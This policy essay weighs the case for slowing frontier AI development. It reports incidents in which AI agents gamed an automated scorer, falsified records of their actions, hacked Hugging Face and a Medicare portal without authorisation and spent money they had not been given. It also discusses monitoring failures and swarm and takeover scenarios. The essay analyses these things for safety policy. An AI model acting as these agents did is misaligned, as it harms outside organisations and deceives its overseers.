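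Governments sometimes restrict things without knowing how they cause harm. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, about 30 years before researchers matched a chemical in smoke to particular mutations in lung tumours. Statistics on smokers' deaths were enough to show what to discourage. There are no such statistics for an AI catastrophe, so it matters more to explain how one would happen.

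The right policy can depend on which harm is named. For the threat they model, Dubber and Lazar recommend keeping autonomous cyberweapons away from rogue actors, researching defences against them, and giving essential services backups that work without computers. A government could do all three without slowing the development of frontier models.

The 2023 pause letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. Within days, the DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* objected to the letter. The statement starts from harms that already exist and argues that AI's harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter* (Coldewey, 2023) quotes its complaint about worker exploitation, data theft and the concentration of power. The statement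 calls for laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs, and hold them accountable for what their products generate.

They therefore name both the harms and the responsible parties, which the signers of the pause letter largely failed to do. But existing harms are no evidence against future ones, and the same legislature can deal with both. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) makes the related proposal that policymakers first work out which harms are most likely, because speculation is "bound only by the limits of the imagination". This is useful, but likelihood can't be the only criterion, since a government reasonably spends money on preventing nuclear war as well as car accidents.

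Anton Leicht, who studies AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, offers a way around the demand for a specific mechanism. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes the concern behind pacing as "not one specific risk" but AI developing faster than people's ability to deal with it. Passing a law may take longer than a generation of models lasts. Companies may still be fixing the weaknesses that one powerful hacking model found when someone releases a comparable model for anyone to download. This explains how the usual protections could fail, without predicting which harm would come first. That is enough to justify a general slowdown, provided someone will use the time to strengthen those protections.

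If slowing AI had no downsides, a vague warning would be reason enough to do it, so the conclusion that vague arguments cannot justify a slowdown depends on slowdowns having large downsides. Narayanan and Kapoor argue for this premise. They think AI is a "normal" technology, like electricity or the internet, and that if they are right about this, drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse. They prefer to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient.

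Their main reason is that both the benefits and the risks of AI come mostly from its use, and that new technologies spread slowly, so the speed of AI research matters little. Factories, for example, took decades to become more productive after electric power arrived, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. A study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

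The argument from slow adoption is more convincing about hospitals than about AI companies. A company that uses its newest model to build the next one does not have to wait decades for customers to adopt it. Pacing is aimed at what happens inside these companies, where the argument is weakest.

### A danger and a remedy are separate claims

The complaint about vagueness runs together two claims, that a danger exists and that we know what to do about it. Some simple notation separates them. Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe without a slowdown, *L* the loss it would cause, *r* the fraction of the risk that a slowdown would remove, and *C* the cost of the slowdown. Then the slowdown is worthwhile if

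*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

Arguments about superintelligence are almost entirely about *p* and *L*. Estimating *r* requires knowing who would comply with a slowdown, what they would do with the extra time, and how everyone else would respond. If companies kept training in secret, *r* could be close to zero. If the slowdown gave the lead to less careful developers, *r* could be negative. In that case a larger *L* makes the slowdown look worse, so arguing for a slowdown requires evidence that it would reduce the risk, even when the possible harm is extinction.

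People often accept the danger without agreeing on a remedy. In May 2023 Altman, Hassabis, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others signed a one-sentence statement (Goudarzi, 2023) that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", but they proposed no policy.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) shares Amodei's worry but wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, which Amodei rejects. They differ partly over how much time safety requires. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei seems to expect more from a slowdown within the United States.

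Taking the technology very seriously can even be a reason to oppose slowing it. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning but allows that their policy conclusions may be correct. Its author worries that a slowdown would hold back a country's defences while its adversaries improve their weapons.

People can also support a remedy without accepting the danger used to justify it. The Stochastic Parrots authors accused the pause letter's signers of "fearmongering and AI hype", according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Yet they supported several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks to distinguish synthetic from real media.

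Sometimes the proposed remedy doesn't match the danger. Manheim (2023), in *What's in a Pause?*, argued for an eventual moratorium partly by pointing to harm that AI could already do, such as helping to design chemical weapons. A commenter objected that the chemistry example came from a special-purpose model, which a pause on frontier language models would not affect. Manheim answered that governments needed to track computing power in both cases, which is a reason for tracking but not for a pause.

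The complaint that AI-risk claims are vague is therefore a poor reason to dismiss the danger, but it is fair to demand specifics from anyone who proposes a slowdown.

### The questions a slowdown must answer

Supporters of slowing AI have made this demand themselves. Manheim wrote in 2023 that it was "not particularly meaningful to agree or disagree with a policy that has no details", and asked what a moratorium would include, when and how it would work, and what steps would lead to it. Three years later Leicht made the same complaint about pacing, saying "no one knows what that means". He thinks that, as a result, opponents attack proposals nobody has made and supporters promise benefits no actual policy would bring.

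Leicht exaggerates a little. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* had already set out four options, with figures, in August. Larsen and Dean (2026) published a detailed plan in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* on the same day as his essay. But a few detailed plans do not amount to an agreed meaning, and Leicht expects the lack of one to matter soon. He predicts that if politicians become alarmed before anyone has a workable design, they will do something blunt, such as shutting down one or two companies.

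Manheim's and Leicht's essays, together with a few of the complaints about the 2023 letter, lead to seven questions.

1. Which harm is the slowdown meant to prevent, and how would delay prevent it? Leicht warns against confusing pacing with safety rules. One can want models to pass safety tests without wanting AI to develop more slowly, and the other way round.

2. Who has to slow down, and who can make them? Bernoff, in *Don’t be fooled. The call to pause AI research is purely symbolic*, criticised the pause letter's signers for listing things that should happen with "no indication of who should do it". Manheim thought that a halt by one company or country would mostly help the least responsible developers, and so wanted an agreement that covered both countries and international companies.

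3. What exactly does the rule limit? Margaret Mitchell, one of the Stochastic Parrots authors, told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". Manheim's own proposal, a ban from 2025 on unreviewed systems "larger than GPT-4", had a similar problem, because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, ask whether the standard should concern models' capabilities or the way companies divide their computing power between research and customers. Leicht's own essay distinguishes limits on resources, on safety and on speed. A rule also needs exceptions. Manheim would have left existing models in use and allowed safety research to continue, as long as it did not involve building dangerous systems.

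4. When does the slowdown start, what should people do with the time, and what ends it? Manheim expected any fixed rule to become outdated quickly. He preferred a permanent body that could ban each dangerous type of model indefinitely and relax the ban once experts agreed that the type was safe enough.

5. How can outsiders check that companies comply? In 2023 Manheim believed that nobody could monitor an immediate pause, let alone enforce it, and feared that companies would "keep doing everything and delay releases slightly". Leicht and Singer still described the science of verification as "nascent" in September 2026.

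6. What happens if a rival country refuses to join, or joins and cheats? Leicht thinks the American lead is now large enough that Congress or the president might slow AI without a deal with China. Lifland would use a pause to seek such a deal, and would resume development, as slowly as possible, only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race.

7. Who answers for a breach? Manheim wanted governments to clarify their legal powers to ban or restrict models that break existing laws. As a temporary measure, he also suggested making developers, application providers and users jointly liable for misuse, so that an injured person could claim the full amount from any one of them.

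## Harms that have already happened, and whether a slowdown would have prevented them

It is easiest to judge whether a slowdown would prevent a harm after the harm has happened, because there are logs, documents and witnesses. The main cases so far are an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, a breach of an Australian government website, four break-ins during tests of Anthropic's models, the deaths of young people who used the chatbot service Character.AI, and a military strike on a school in Iran.

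For each of these harms, a narrower remedy than a slowdown would probably have been enough. The Hugging Face attack is still some reason to slow down, because it may be an early sign of something worse.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one.) OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found.

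OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve hidden data. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be hacked in the intended way. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. About 95% of those that later joined the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not intend to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

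On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task began leaving messages for other agents in a system that OpenAI used to supply them with software. Over the next five days, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Within hours they worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it, so they put most of their effort into finding ways to fool the scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

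About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% joined in, even though agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Some refused. The agents gained nothing, because OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they were trying to beat.

The damage was limited. By OpenAI's account, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users rely on. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists, but did not say what this cost. Fortune (2026) reported that the episode was costing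 OpenAI millions, but added that OpenAI may have covered this with computing power it would otherwise have used for research.

The outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and estimated that these covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June through 13 July. This left out the first message boards, which agents set up in May, and a break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued until 19 July. The researchers also agreed not to examine how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had also used a German wiki as a message board, and that OpenAI had apparently chosen not to disclose this.

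The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. The researchers did not catch the model lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified the record of its actions, although every case they found looked like a small trial of the technique. The basic facts of the attack are well supported, since Hugging Face's own logs show it too. The account of the attacking agents' motives is less certain, because it depends on excerpts that an AI model chose.

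The case easily passes the five-part test. Hugging Face lost private data and staff time in an intrusion between 11 and 13 July. The intrusion happened because OpenAI ran persistent agents with reduced safeguards in a test environment that was not fully cut off from the internet, and OpenAI could have prevented it. People could also check the claim, because on 20 July OpenAI told Hugging Face which stolen credentials it had found among its agents' files, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own investigation.

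OpenAI had several chances to stop the attack before it began:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test but advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after the agents had crashed the software supply system, staff discovered that someone had taken administrator control of it. They repaired the system, and testing resumed on 7 July.

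Four days later, agents were inside Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI did not know this until a week after the attack ended. The company already had software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic because OpenAI made it after studying the attack, but the discovery on 5 July was already a good reason to stop.

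### Other break-ins by AI agents

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. When that failed, it hacked a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but did not notify the agency until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for tips from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours.

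OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said the agent was not believed to have reached personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). The loss was therefore small, mainly the confidentiality of some internal files and the time officials spent investigating. OpenAI could have prevented it by keeping an agent with reduced safeguards off the open internet, and Services Australia could have done so by fixing the flaw in its portal.

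This was one of many such cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents by mid-October. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI found out months later. In one, an agent paid with money from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it, after reasoning that the owner had effectively abandoned the money.

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to review about 141,000 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The company disclosed a fourth incident in September. *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* (Paganini, 2026) explains that all four happened because an outside testing partner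 had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation. The models came across evidence that their targets were real but discounted it, and Anthropic judged their behaviour reckless. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The event, the condition and the responsible parties are clear, but the loss is not. A break-in whose target loses little more than the time spent investigating it is closer to a near miss than a serious harm.

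### Deaths linked to AI products

The other two cases involve far greater losses, but the role of AI is harder to establish.

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of its chatbots. Other families also sued. In January 2026 the company and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle several of the suits, so no jury decided whether the chatbots caused the deaths. Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* reports that Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026.

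The families can identify who died, which product was involved and who could have made it safer. Causation is the weak point in their claims because a suicide usually has several causes, but a court can at least examine the chat logs. The obvious remedies are rules for the product, such as an age limit or a requirement to interrupt the conversation and offer help when a user mentions suicide. Slowing frontier development would have done little to prevent these deaths, because a companion chatbot does not need a frontier model. The pause proposed in 2023 would not have affected these chatbots, since it covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4.

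The deadliest case is a strike on a school in the city of Minab, which killed about 120 children during the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. American forces were using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, which helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

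Nobody disputes who the victims were, but it is still unknown whether AI helped to put the school on the target list or led officers to approve it with less care. The Pentagon's records could settle this. If the intelligence was out of date, a person working with paper maps could have made the same mistake, and the remedy is to check every target against recent information. If officers approved targets too quickly because software supplied them so fast, the remedy is to limit how quickly the military acts on such lists. The military could make either change without AI companies slowing down.

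### What would have prevented these harms

| Case | Main loss | Weakest answer in the five-part test | Most direct prevention | Would slower frontier development have prevented it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Private data, credentials and staff time | None | Isolated tests, monitoring, and stopping after the July alert | Only if OpenAI had used the time to fix its testing |
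| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Confidentiality of some government files | Size of the loss | No open internet access for the agent; a more secure portal | Only if OpenAI had used the time to fix its testing |
| Anthropic's tests, from April 2026 | Unauthorised access to outside systems | What the organisations lost | A correctly configured test environment | Probably not |
| Character.AI, lawsuits from 2024 | Young people's lives | Whether the chatbots caused the deaths | Age limits and suicide safeguards | No |
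| Minab, 2026 | About 120 children's lives | The role of AI | Better checks on targets | Probably not |

The answers for OpenAI are conditional because a delay alone does not prevent harm. If the company had trained the same model a year later and tested it in the same environment, the attack would probably have happened a year later. Restricting public release would not have helped, since the main model was never meant for release.

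A short pause at the right moment would have helped, though. If OpenAI had been required to stop testing in early July until it understood how its agents had taken over an internal system, it might well have found the message board and restarted with better controls. It did something similar after the attack, when it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models and moved staff to security and safety work. In late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run. One of its security engineers told a conference that OpenAI was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

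OpenAI's own account suggests that testing resumed after two days because of poor communication, though competitive pressure may also have contributed. Some staff had known about a message board since May, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not realise it existed or why it mattered, a mistake that a slower company could also make.

### A warning or a containment failure

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, thinks the attack was a warning of something far worse. Six months earlier, a typical documented case of cheating involved a single agent that edited a test or opened a file of answers. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together on projects that outlasted many of them. She thinks another jump of this size could lead to agents running a hidden operation inside an AI company. In late August she expected them to be capable of this within about six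 months, and she thinks such an operation could eventually lead to an AI takeover. Amodei also treats the attack as a warning, and gave it as one of his two reasons for pacing.

McKerchar, who writes for the security company Sophos, instead called it "more of a containment story than an attacker story". He argues that the outcome still depends on the same security basics that have mattered for three decades. His view has considerable merit. OpenAI gave persistent agents impossible tasks, switched off safeguards and missed several warnings, yet the damage was minor. The company later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make its models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test.

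But the attack was not just a product of an artificial test. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was doing ordinary research. In another case, the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a cybersecurity test, deliberately and not through a misconfiguration, and the model took unauthorised actions on live systems, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Both agents lacked some of the usual safeguards, so these cases are weaker evidence about models in public use.

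Containment also leaves the cause of the cheating in place. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had reinforced it. To fix this, companies have to change how they train models and then check that the change worked. That work takes time, which is the best argument for a slowdown that the incidents provide.

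The two readings imply different outcomes as companies improve their security. OpenAI says it has blocked models from the live internet during training and testing, and now monitors all of that activity. If break-outs become rare while models keep improving, McKerchar is probably right, and a slowdown would do little to prevent this type of harm. If newer models escape from environments that held older ones, containment is not keeping up with the models, and the case for a slowdown gets stronger. The fairest test would be to run successive models on the same tasks behind the same safeguards.

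It also matters whom the agents try to deceive. In the July transcripts, agents tampered with records to fool an automated scorer, and investigators found no sign that they were trying to fool people. Agents that deliberately hid from human investigators would be much stronger evidence for Cotra's view. A few months without a disclosed incident would not be good evidence against it, because OpenAI took months to discover most of the incidents it has disclosed. The latest occurred on 6 October, after OpenAI had announced its new controls. A model it used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

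## Harms that are forecast

Most forecasts of harm describe a chain of steps, and people can test some of those steps before the harm happens. Three forecasts matter most to the case for slowing AI: a swarm of agents that takes over much of the internet, a biological attack by someone who had help from a model, and an AI takeover. In each, the evidence is strongest for the early steps, and there is none for the harm itself.

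### A swarm of agents on the internet

In September 2026 Amodei imagined a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to seize "the entire internet" by building a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers controlled remotely), and that the damage could run to hundreds of billions of dollars. For comparison, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that all cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year.

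Many security professionals were unconvinced. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, quotes Greg Notch of the security company Expel, who complained that anyone can invent such plots if they don't have to show how to get "from the concept to reality". Amodei's forecast needs roughly five steps:

1. A model can carry out a whole attack by itself. Anterola and colleagues give results for a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, never finished in 10 attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, finished 6 times out of 10. But *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that models cannot yet complete a whole attack on a well-defended target without help.
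2. Many agents join an attack that nobody asked for. This happened in July, although OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test. Amodei assumes that more capable models will be about as misaligned.
3. The agents move to computers that their developer does not control. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, describes how in Ortutay (2026), *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*. An agent could rent computing power from a cloud provider, which might not realise who its customer was. This assumes that nobody notices in time.
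4. They gain control of much of the internet. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify thinks this is nearly impossible, because the internet consists of many separate networks and technologies. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, another security company, replies that agents would only need to compromise a few widely used software providers. In 2024 one security firm's faulty update grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, so a single provider can indeed do global damage.
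5. They keep control long enough to do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. There is no evidence for this step yet.

The argument depends most on the third step. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Ortutay that the best current models need massive data centres, so very few computers could host a runaway copy. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, says money is a similar limit. An ordinary botnet costs little to run, but running a swarm means continually paying for compute or using a commercial model that its provider can cut off.

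This is a good objection to a scenario where a swarm runs on hijacked home computers. It is weaker against one where a few agents run in rented data centres and direct ordinary malware on millions of devices. Researchers at the company Calif have already used AI models to help build a worm that could hijack WeChat accounts and spread to the victims' contacts without anyone clicking anything. Lee's point about cutting off the supply of compute would still apply, because defenders could try to find the few data centres involved.

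Amodei's forecast is about what a swarm could do, so a year in which no swarm does harm would not prove him wrong. A better test is whether, by September 2027, any model can complete an attack on a defended test network and then keep itself running on rented machines without the defenders noticing.

### Help with a biological attack

In June 2026 Amodei wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" the cyber risks. The usual forecast is that someone with little training who wants to cause an epidemic gets the missing knowledge from a model, manages the practical work, and kills many people.

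The evidence is strongest that AI can give non-experts the relevant biological knowledge. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave non-experts up to 13 hours on computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with access to AI models did much better than those without, and on several tests they outscored experts.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which novices did real laboratory tasks with either AI models or the internet alone. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% with the internet alone. The tasks proved much harder, so the trial was too small to measure the difference reliably, though it did show some effect of AI on progress through individual steps. The models were also more than a year older than today's.

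The remaining steps rest on expert judgement alone. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained certain capabilities. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a simple model of attackers who act alone. If AI made many more science graduates able to do the laboratory work and helped them plan, the annual probability of an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. That figure is an average over many years with no such epidemic and the rare year in which one kills about 1.4 million people.

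Anterola and colleagues tried to set a numerical danger threshold for biology and decided that the evidence was too thin.

### An AI takeover

The best-known detailed story of an AI takeover is *AI 2027*, a scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. In the darker of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. The scenario therefore describes a specific harmful event, which many broader warnings do not.

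| Step in the scenario | Evidence so far | What the scenario assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI does most of OpenBrain's research | Models already write most of the leading developers' code | That this compresses years of progress into months |
| A model called Agent-4 turns against its developer but appears to comply | In July, agents falsified records to fool an automated scorer | That a model would deceive people too, for aims of its own |
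| A shrinking number of people oversee it, and they miss the warning signs | OpenAI found most of its incidents months late | That nobody stops the work in time |
| Agent-4 shapes its successor, Agent-5, to suit itself | None outside experiments | That a model can reliably pass on its aims |
| The AI gains the physical means to remove people | None | That people hand over those means or cannot defend them |

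The forecast dates have also moved. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, published in December 2025 by the team that wrote the scenario, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the team's earlier model had. Three months later, the AI Futures Project had moved back towards shorter timelines. Such changes matter a great deal to a government deciding when to slow AI, though they do not make the chain of steps less plausible.

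Other writers are more confident and give less detail. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call loss of control the "default outcome" if someone builds superintelligence soon. They cite earlier papers for the reasons and devote their own to how governments might respond. (This Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is not the Mechanize founder.)

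### Risk models for AI-assisted cyberattacks

Forecasters have far more data on cybercrime than on epidemics or takeovers, because criminals attack companies every day. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each, they calculated

expected annual harm = *N* × *a* × *P* × *D*

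where *N* is the number of attackers, *a* is how often each one tries per year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *D* is the damage from a success. *P* is itself a product, because an attacker has to get through every stage of the attack. With five stages and an 80% chance at each, *P* is about 33%. If AI raised each chance to 90%, *P* would be 59%, so modest help at every stage can nearly double the number of successful attacks. (These percentages are invented.)

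The researchers first used crime data and expert review to estimate each number for a world in which criminals get no real help from AI. They then asked experts how the numbers would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular test problem. The problems came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence, then discussed the answers with the others and revised them. Finally, the researchers ran a simulation that repeatedly drew random values from the experts' ranges to produce a spread of possible harms.

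Murray and colleagues invited 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Those nine covered only one type of attack, ransomware against small businesses. For the other eight types of attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered as five invented experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible ones.

With the AI of late 2025, the estimated harm rose for seven of the nine types of attack, most for phishing. It fell for the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The drop is partly an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those in the original data, which lowered the averages.

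These estimates are very uncertain. For ransomware against small businesses, the human experts' estimates of the increase were sometimes more than ten times the simulated ones. One human expert gave a figure three times lower than the no-AI baseline, and another gave the same answer however capable the AI was. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

Anterola and colleagues used a simpler version in July 2026 to estimate how much extra harm would follow if the public had ordinary access to a model like Mythos Preview. Their estimate was about $68 billion a year. All their figures scale with the $500 billion baseline, which has a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, so uncertainty in the baseline alone gives a range of about $14 billion to $136 billion. They chose most of the other inputs themselves and assumed that AI gives defenders no help.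 If defenders' AI cancelled three quarters of the harm from the simplest attacks, the total would fall to about $31 billion.

Both models cover human criminals who use AI for familiar kinds of attack. Murray and colleagues say that entirely new threats would need a different approach. Amodei's swarm is one of these, because there are no past cases for calculating a baseline. His call for pacing is therefore based on a harm that is harder for researchers to measure than the familiar attacks.

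### Hazard rates

Without past cases, people who model loss of control have to start from an assumption about how dangerous each month is. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses a hazard rate, the monthly risk of a catastrophe that has not yet struck. Adding up the monthly rates gives the cumulative hazard, *H*, and the probability of a catastrophe over the whole period is

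*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*)

At 1% a month for a year, *H* is 0.12 and the probability is about 11%. It is slightly less than 12% because the catastrophe can happen only once, so each later month adds risk only if the earlier ones passed without it. The same 1% a month for ten years gives about 70%. This is why some proposals cap monthly risk.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, borrows Bostrom's distinction between two sources of danger. State hazard comes from keeping a model of a given capability in use, and builds up month by month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability advances, not on how long that takes.

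So slowing down can raise the chance of catastrophe. Gan's baseline scenario has a cumulative hazard of about 1.39, half from the state hazard and half from the step hazard, which means a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a slowdown doubled the time spent at each level of capability, and nobody learned anything useful about safety in the extra months, the state hazard would double, the step hazard would stay the same, and the chance of catastrophe would rise to about 88%. If safety research in that time halved both hazards throughout, the chance would instead fall to about 65%. The case for delay therefore depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the hazards, which Gan points out nobody has measured.

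The 75% is an input to the model, not an estimate of the real risk, and comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a companion paper on treaties, Gan (2026) says the scenario's numbers "are not estimates" of catastrophe risk, treats 75% as the top of a range, and also reports results for 25%. This is easy to miss in the first paper's abstract, where a policy leaves "8 percent catastrophe risk, against 75 at full speed". The comparison describes what the policy would achieve if the scenario were true.

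### Whether policymakers should use these probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from the records of millions of similar drivers, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from physics. Nobody has comparable records or theory for an AI takeover, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement, and it is very hard to tell who has good judgement about events that may happen once or never.

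Surveys give this objection some support. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked for the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but a quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005% and another quarter at or above 1%. Removing the risk of a $1 trillion loss is worth $50 million at the lower figure and $10 billion at the higher one. Forecasters who had predicted the laboratory trial more accurately gave answers similar to everyone else's, so relying only on them wouldn't settle the question.

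Surveying more people doesn't necessarily make forecasts more reliable. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, respondents put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. It's more likely that the risks overlap or that respondents used 10% loosely to mean "serious", though some may believe the chance is that high. The survey's examples of a catastrophe also included losses above $100 billion, a fifth of the estimated annual cost of cybercrime.

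The usual reply is that governments already act on expert judgement. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) gives the example of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which uses structured expert estimates of the risks of nuclear power plants. The reply is fair, since reliable statistics on disasters become available only after disasters have happened, and doing nothing also relies on a judgement that the risk is small. But the commission's experts know how the plants are designed and have decades of operating records. The comparison is reasonable for cybercrime, where new data can correct a bad estimate, but much weaker for an AI takeover.

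A rough estimate is still useful when every plausible value leads to the same decision. A measure that cost $20 million a year and prevented the outbreak would be worthwhile at either end of the forecasters' range, but a slowdown that cost billions would not be if the outbreak were the only reason for it.

### Which forecasts can guide a restriction

The biological forecast specifies the harm best. It identifies who would die, in what event, and which model capability would contribute, and further laboratory trials could prove it wrong. But it mainly supports restrictions on access, such as filters, checks on customers and limits on releasing powerful models for anyone to download. Training models more slowly would help only if these safeguards improved in the meantime.

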